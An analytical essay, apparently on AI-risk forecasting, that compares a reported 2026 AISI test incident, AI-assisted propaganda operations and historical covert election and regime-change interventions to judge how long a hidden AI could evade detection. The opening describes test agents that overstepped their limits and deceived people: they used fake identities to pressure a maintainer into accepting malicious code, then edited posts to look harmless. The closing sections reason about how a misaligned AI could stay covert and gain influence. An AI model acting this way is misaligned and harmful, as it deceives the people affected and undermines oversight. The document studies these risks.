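AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a routine test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated computer network. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the public does not use the models in this form. AISI found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents went outside the test and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

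In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

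The agents were trying to complete a test, not to gain political power. AISI can't yet say when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed that everything was part of the exercise. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

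The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. It ended when AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent did not convince the maintainer, and it left traces that the people running the computers could see. A misaligned AI would face both problems as long as it ran on somebody else's machines.

This is still weak evidence that hidden AIs get caught quickly. The agent had no long-term position to protect and made little effort to avoid notice, whereas Agent-5 in *AI 2027* breaks rules only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it. AISI also says it had no monitoring designed to watch these tests as they ran, and that several attempts only narrowly failed. It is now checking older tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

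### Propaganda with an AI's help

More cases come from influence operations in which people use AI as a tool and usually hide who is behind the messages. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of operations that used their models, and rate the impact of many of them on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution. The scale runs from 1 to 6, where 1 means the content stays on one platform and does not spread.

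OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a first group of cases. Its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) adds two Chinese campaigns, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) adds a fake research institute. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes the operation with the highest rating. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* summarises that report.

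| Operation | Audience reached | Rating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese accounts criticising US data centres and tariffs | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 | OpenAI, June |
| About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, most with little visible engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| The "International Burke Institute", promoted from Russia | 10,000–20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 | OpenAI, August |
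| Comments written for a Russian network called Rybar | Over 150,000 views for one post, 57 for another | High 3 | OpenAI, February |
| A fictitious expert commenting on African politics | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page, plus articles on news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI, February |
| A pro-Russian radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |
| A Russian-run think tank in Latin America | Public comments by politicians in several countries | 5 | CNA |

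Most of these operations reached few people, and the writing seems to have made little difference to their reach. ChatGPT wrote both Rybar posts in response to a single prompt, but the popular one was posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers and the other by an account with 827. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state radio or television carried the content. In the October cases, OpenAI found that placing stories in established media reached more people than running fake accounts, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

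A hidden AI would therefore need an audience as well as persuasive arguments. It would have to reach that audience through someone who already had one, such as a newspaper or a politician, and would depend on their continued cooperation. Agent-5 doesn't have this problem, because the people it is trying to influence already talk to it for hours a day.

The Latin American operation came closest to affecting politics. Its operators ran a "Social Research Center" whose local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. Like Sable's helpers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they couldn't reveal who was behind the work because they didn't know. According to KJZZ, the operators also posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with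 the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news report about one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from the country.

The hoax spread far enough to draw a remark from a politician, but that doesn't show that it changed policy, and the politician probably needed little persuading. The developers measured attention, not how many people changed their minds. The operators' claims of success are even less reliable, because they sometimes asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for.

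### How the operators got caught

Several of the operations were discovered because of outsiders. Anthropic began looking into the radio station after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian influence. OpenAI began investigating the fictitious Africa expert after a lead from Meta, which removed his Facebook pages.

In other cases, the operators exposed themselves by using AI. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Some weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI could then search for the campaign's slogans online, and it found that the campaign had almost no audience. None of its YouTube videos had more than four views. An investigation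 of AI-written posts promoting the Burke Institute also led OpenAI to a much larger deception. In a sample of 36 articles on the institute's website, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

The company that runs an AI can see much of what people do with it and should be able to see even more of what the AI itself does, which makes it harder for an AI to hide from its own developer. But these operators were careless. They wrote down their plans in plain language and sent them to a company that was looking for people like them, whereas an AI has no need to write progress reports for a boss.

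Two of the deceptions lasted over a year. OpenAI exposed the Burke Institute 18 months after its website was registered. The Iranian operation in OpenAI's October report placed nearly 100 articles under invented bylines over about 15 months, and about a dozen real outlets published or syndicated them. If these two were typical and the risk of exposure were constant, it would be about 6% a month. Only about 11% of such operations would stay secret for 36 months, compared with 48% in the worked example.

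But we know about these two only because OpenAI found them. Suppose eight similar operations had run for 18 months each without being noticed. The total would then be two exposures in 177 months of activity, a monthly risk of only a little over 1%. The eight are hypothetical, but we can't rule out that some operations went undetected.

The figures for reach probably also understate what a successful hidden operation could do. Developers sometimes stop an operation before it has built an audience, and they can't assess the ones they miss. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so the typical operation it caught may have achieved even less.

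Exposure does not always remove an operation's accounts. OpenAI first reported on a network called Newstop Africa in October 2024. The network's main X account was still up in August 2025, although it had only 172 followers (OpenAI, 2025).

### Open and secret help in elections

Governments have interfered in foreign elections often enough to allow a comparison between open and secret methods. The political scientist Dov Levin made one in *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (2016). He looked for cases between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to help or hurt one side in another country's national election. He counted only actions that risked significant harm or expense to the intervening country or the one holding the election, so a mild expression of preference would hardly qualify.

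Levin found 117 interventions, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. They took place in about one in nine of the competitive elections he examined. Around two-thirds were secret. He counts an intervention as secret if voters did not know about it before they voted, even if it became public later.

On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's share of the vote by about three percentage points, enough to decide a close election but not most others. Open interventions were more effective than secret ones, which counts against the view that influence works best when it is hidden.

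Italy's 1948 election shows one likely reason. The United States secretly gave money to the Christian Democrats, but it also warned publicly that American aid would stop if the Communists won. The money could help in secret, but the threat could sway only voters who heard it and knew who was making it. Similarly, a hidden AI can slant the information voters receive, but it can't promise them cheaper medicine for their support or threaten to withdraw its services if they refuse without revealing its involvement.

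The comparison does not show that secret interventions would have worked better if they had been open. Levin argues that great powers usually work with a party inside the country, which can tell them whether public help would backfire. They therefore tend to intervene openly where that is likely to work. Where voters would resent foreign help, secrecy may still have been the better choice, even though it achieved less than openness did elsewhere.

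### Secret attempts to change governments

A takeover is more ambitious than winning an election. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments between 1947 and 1989. An attempt was covert if the United States meant to hide its role, or at least to be able to deny it. The side the United States supported came to power in 25 of the 64 covert attempts (39%).

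This measure of success is generous because it leaves out whether the new government did what its patron wanted, and Downes's work on installed leaders suggests that many would not have. Six overt attempts are too few for a reliable comparison. They also differed from the covert ones, because a government that sends its own army has usually committed far more to the outcome.

Success rates varied widely by method. O'Rourke's earlier count, for the *Washington Post* in 2016, included 66 covert operations. She found that the United States had backed armed groups 36 times but toppled only five governments that way. When it secretly funded or advised parties in elections, its side won 12 times out of 16. Many of those parties were already ahead in the polls, so some would have won without help.

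This pattern supports the quieter scenarios. Agent-5 gives useful advice to officials who already hold power, which is much more like helping a popular party than arming rebels. But the pattern also makes it harder to tell how much the hidden helper contributes. If an AI mainly helps people who were going to win anyway, it may gain their gratitude without much influence over what happens.

"Covert" also often meant only that the government did not admit its role. American newspapers reported on the training of Cuban exiles before the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, and the invasion failed within days. The United States was embarrassed, but no one could shut it down as people might shut down an AI. O'Rourke's figures therefore measure how often deniable operations succeeded, including some that much of the world knew about.

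### The secrets that nobody found

Levin and O'Rourke could study only operations that left evidence in sources such as archives, official inquiries, memoirs or the press. Some secret operations are presumably still unknown, and leaving them out affects each estimate differently.

As with Grimes's three scandals, secrets that were never exposed are missing from the data, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Opened archives reduce this bias by revealing operations that never became scandals. For example, the secret interventions Levin studied all stayed hidden from voters until election day, though historians now know about them.

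Levin's list of open interventions should be nearly complete, since voters heard about them at the time. Nearly all the missing interventions must therefore be secret, so the secret share was probably higher than two-thirds. Levin also counts the elections with these missing interventions as free of interference. If some of the interventions worked, his comparison group includes parties that benefited from them, and his estimate of about three points is slightly too low.

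It is less clear whether the missing cases make Levin's gap between open and secret interventions too large or too small. If the unknown operations were the skilful ones, secret help works better than Levin found, and openness has less of an advantage. But some secret help may have achieved so little that no memoir mentions it, which would give openness more of an advantage.

O'Rourke's success rate is probably too low as well, because failed coups tend to produce arrests, trials and angry exiles, which make them easier for historians to discover. If the data missed 14 successes and no failures, the true rate would be 50% rather than 39%. But it is hard to believe that the United States replaced 14 governments without historians noticing its part in any of them. The data could also be missing minor plots that it abandoned early, which would lower the rate. It therefore seems fairly safe to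 conclude that most covert attempts by the United States in this period failed, though a more secretive government might have done better.

### From governments to an AI

Levin's finding about threats and promises should apply reasonably well to an AI, because it depends on what voters know and not on who is trying to influence them. The advantage of a willing local partner should carry over too. An AI that openly backed a candidate might cause the same resentment that a foreign government would, and the candidate would be well placed to warn the AI of this.

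The rates themselves are a poor guide to an AI's chances. The CIA relied on officers, exiles and generals who could change sides or talk to journalists, and it operated in countries where it was an outsider. An AI might need few helpers who knew what it was doing, and officials could invite it into the offices it wanted to influence. It could also tell a consistent story across thousands of conversations, although the isolated copies of Agent-4 fail to do this in one ending of *AI 2027*. These differences suggest that an AI could do better than governments have.

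Governments had other advantages, including money, embassies and armies. They could fail and try again, so a 39% success rate was good enough for them to continue. An AI that expected its first exposure to be fatal could not accept those odds. It would have to reject most of the coups and bribes that governments tried, and stick to actions that looked innocent even to someone watching. It would probably stay hidden for longer than governments did, but it would gain less from each action.
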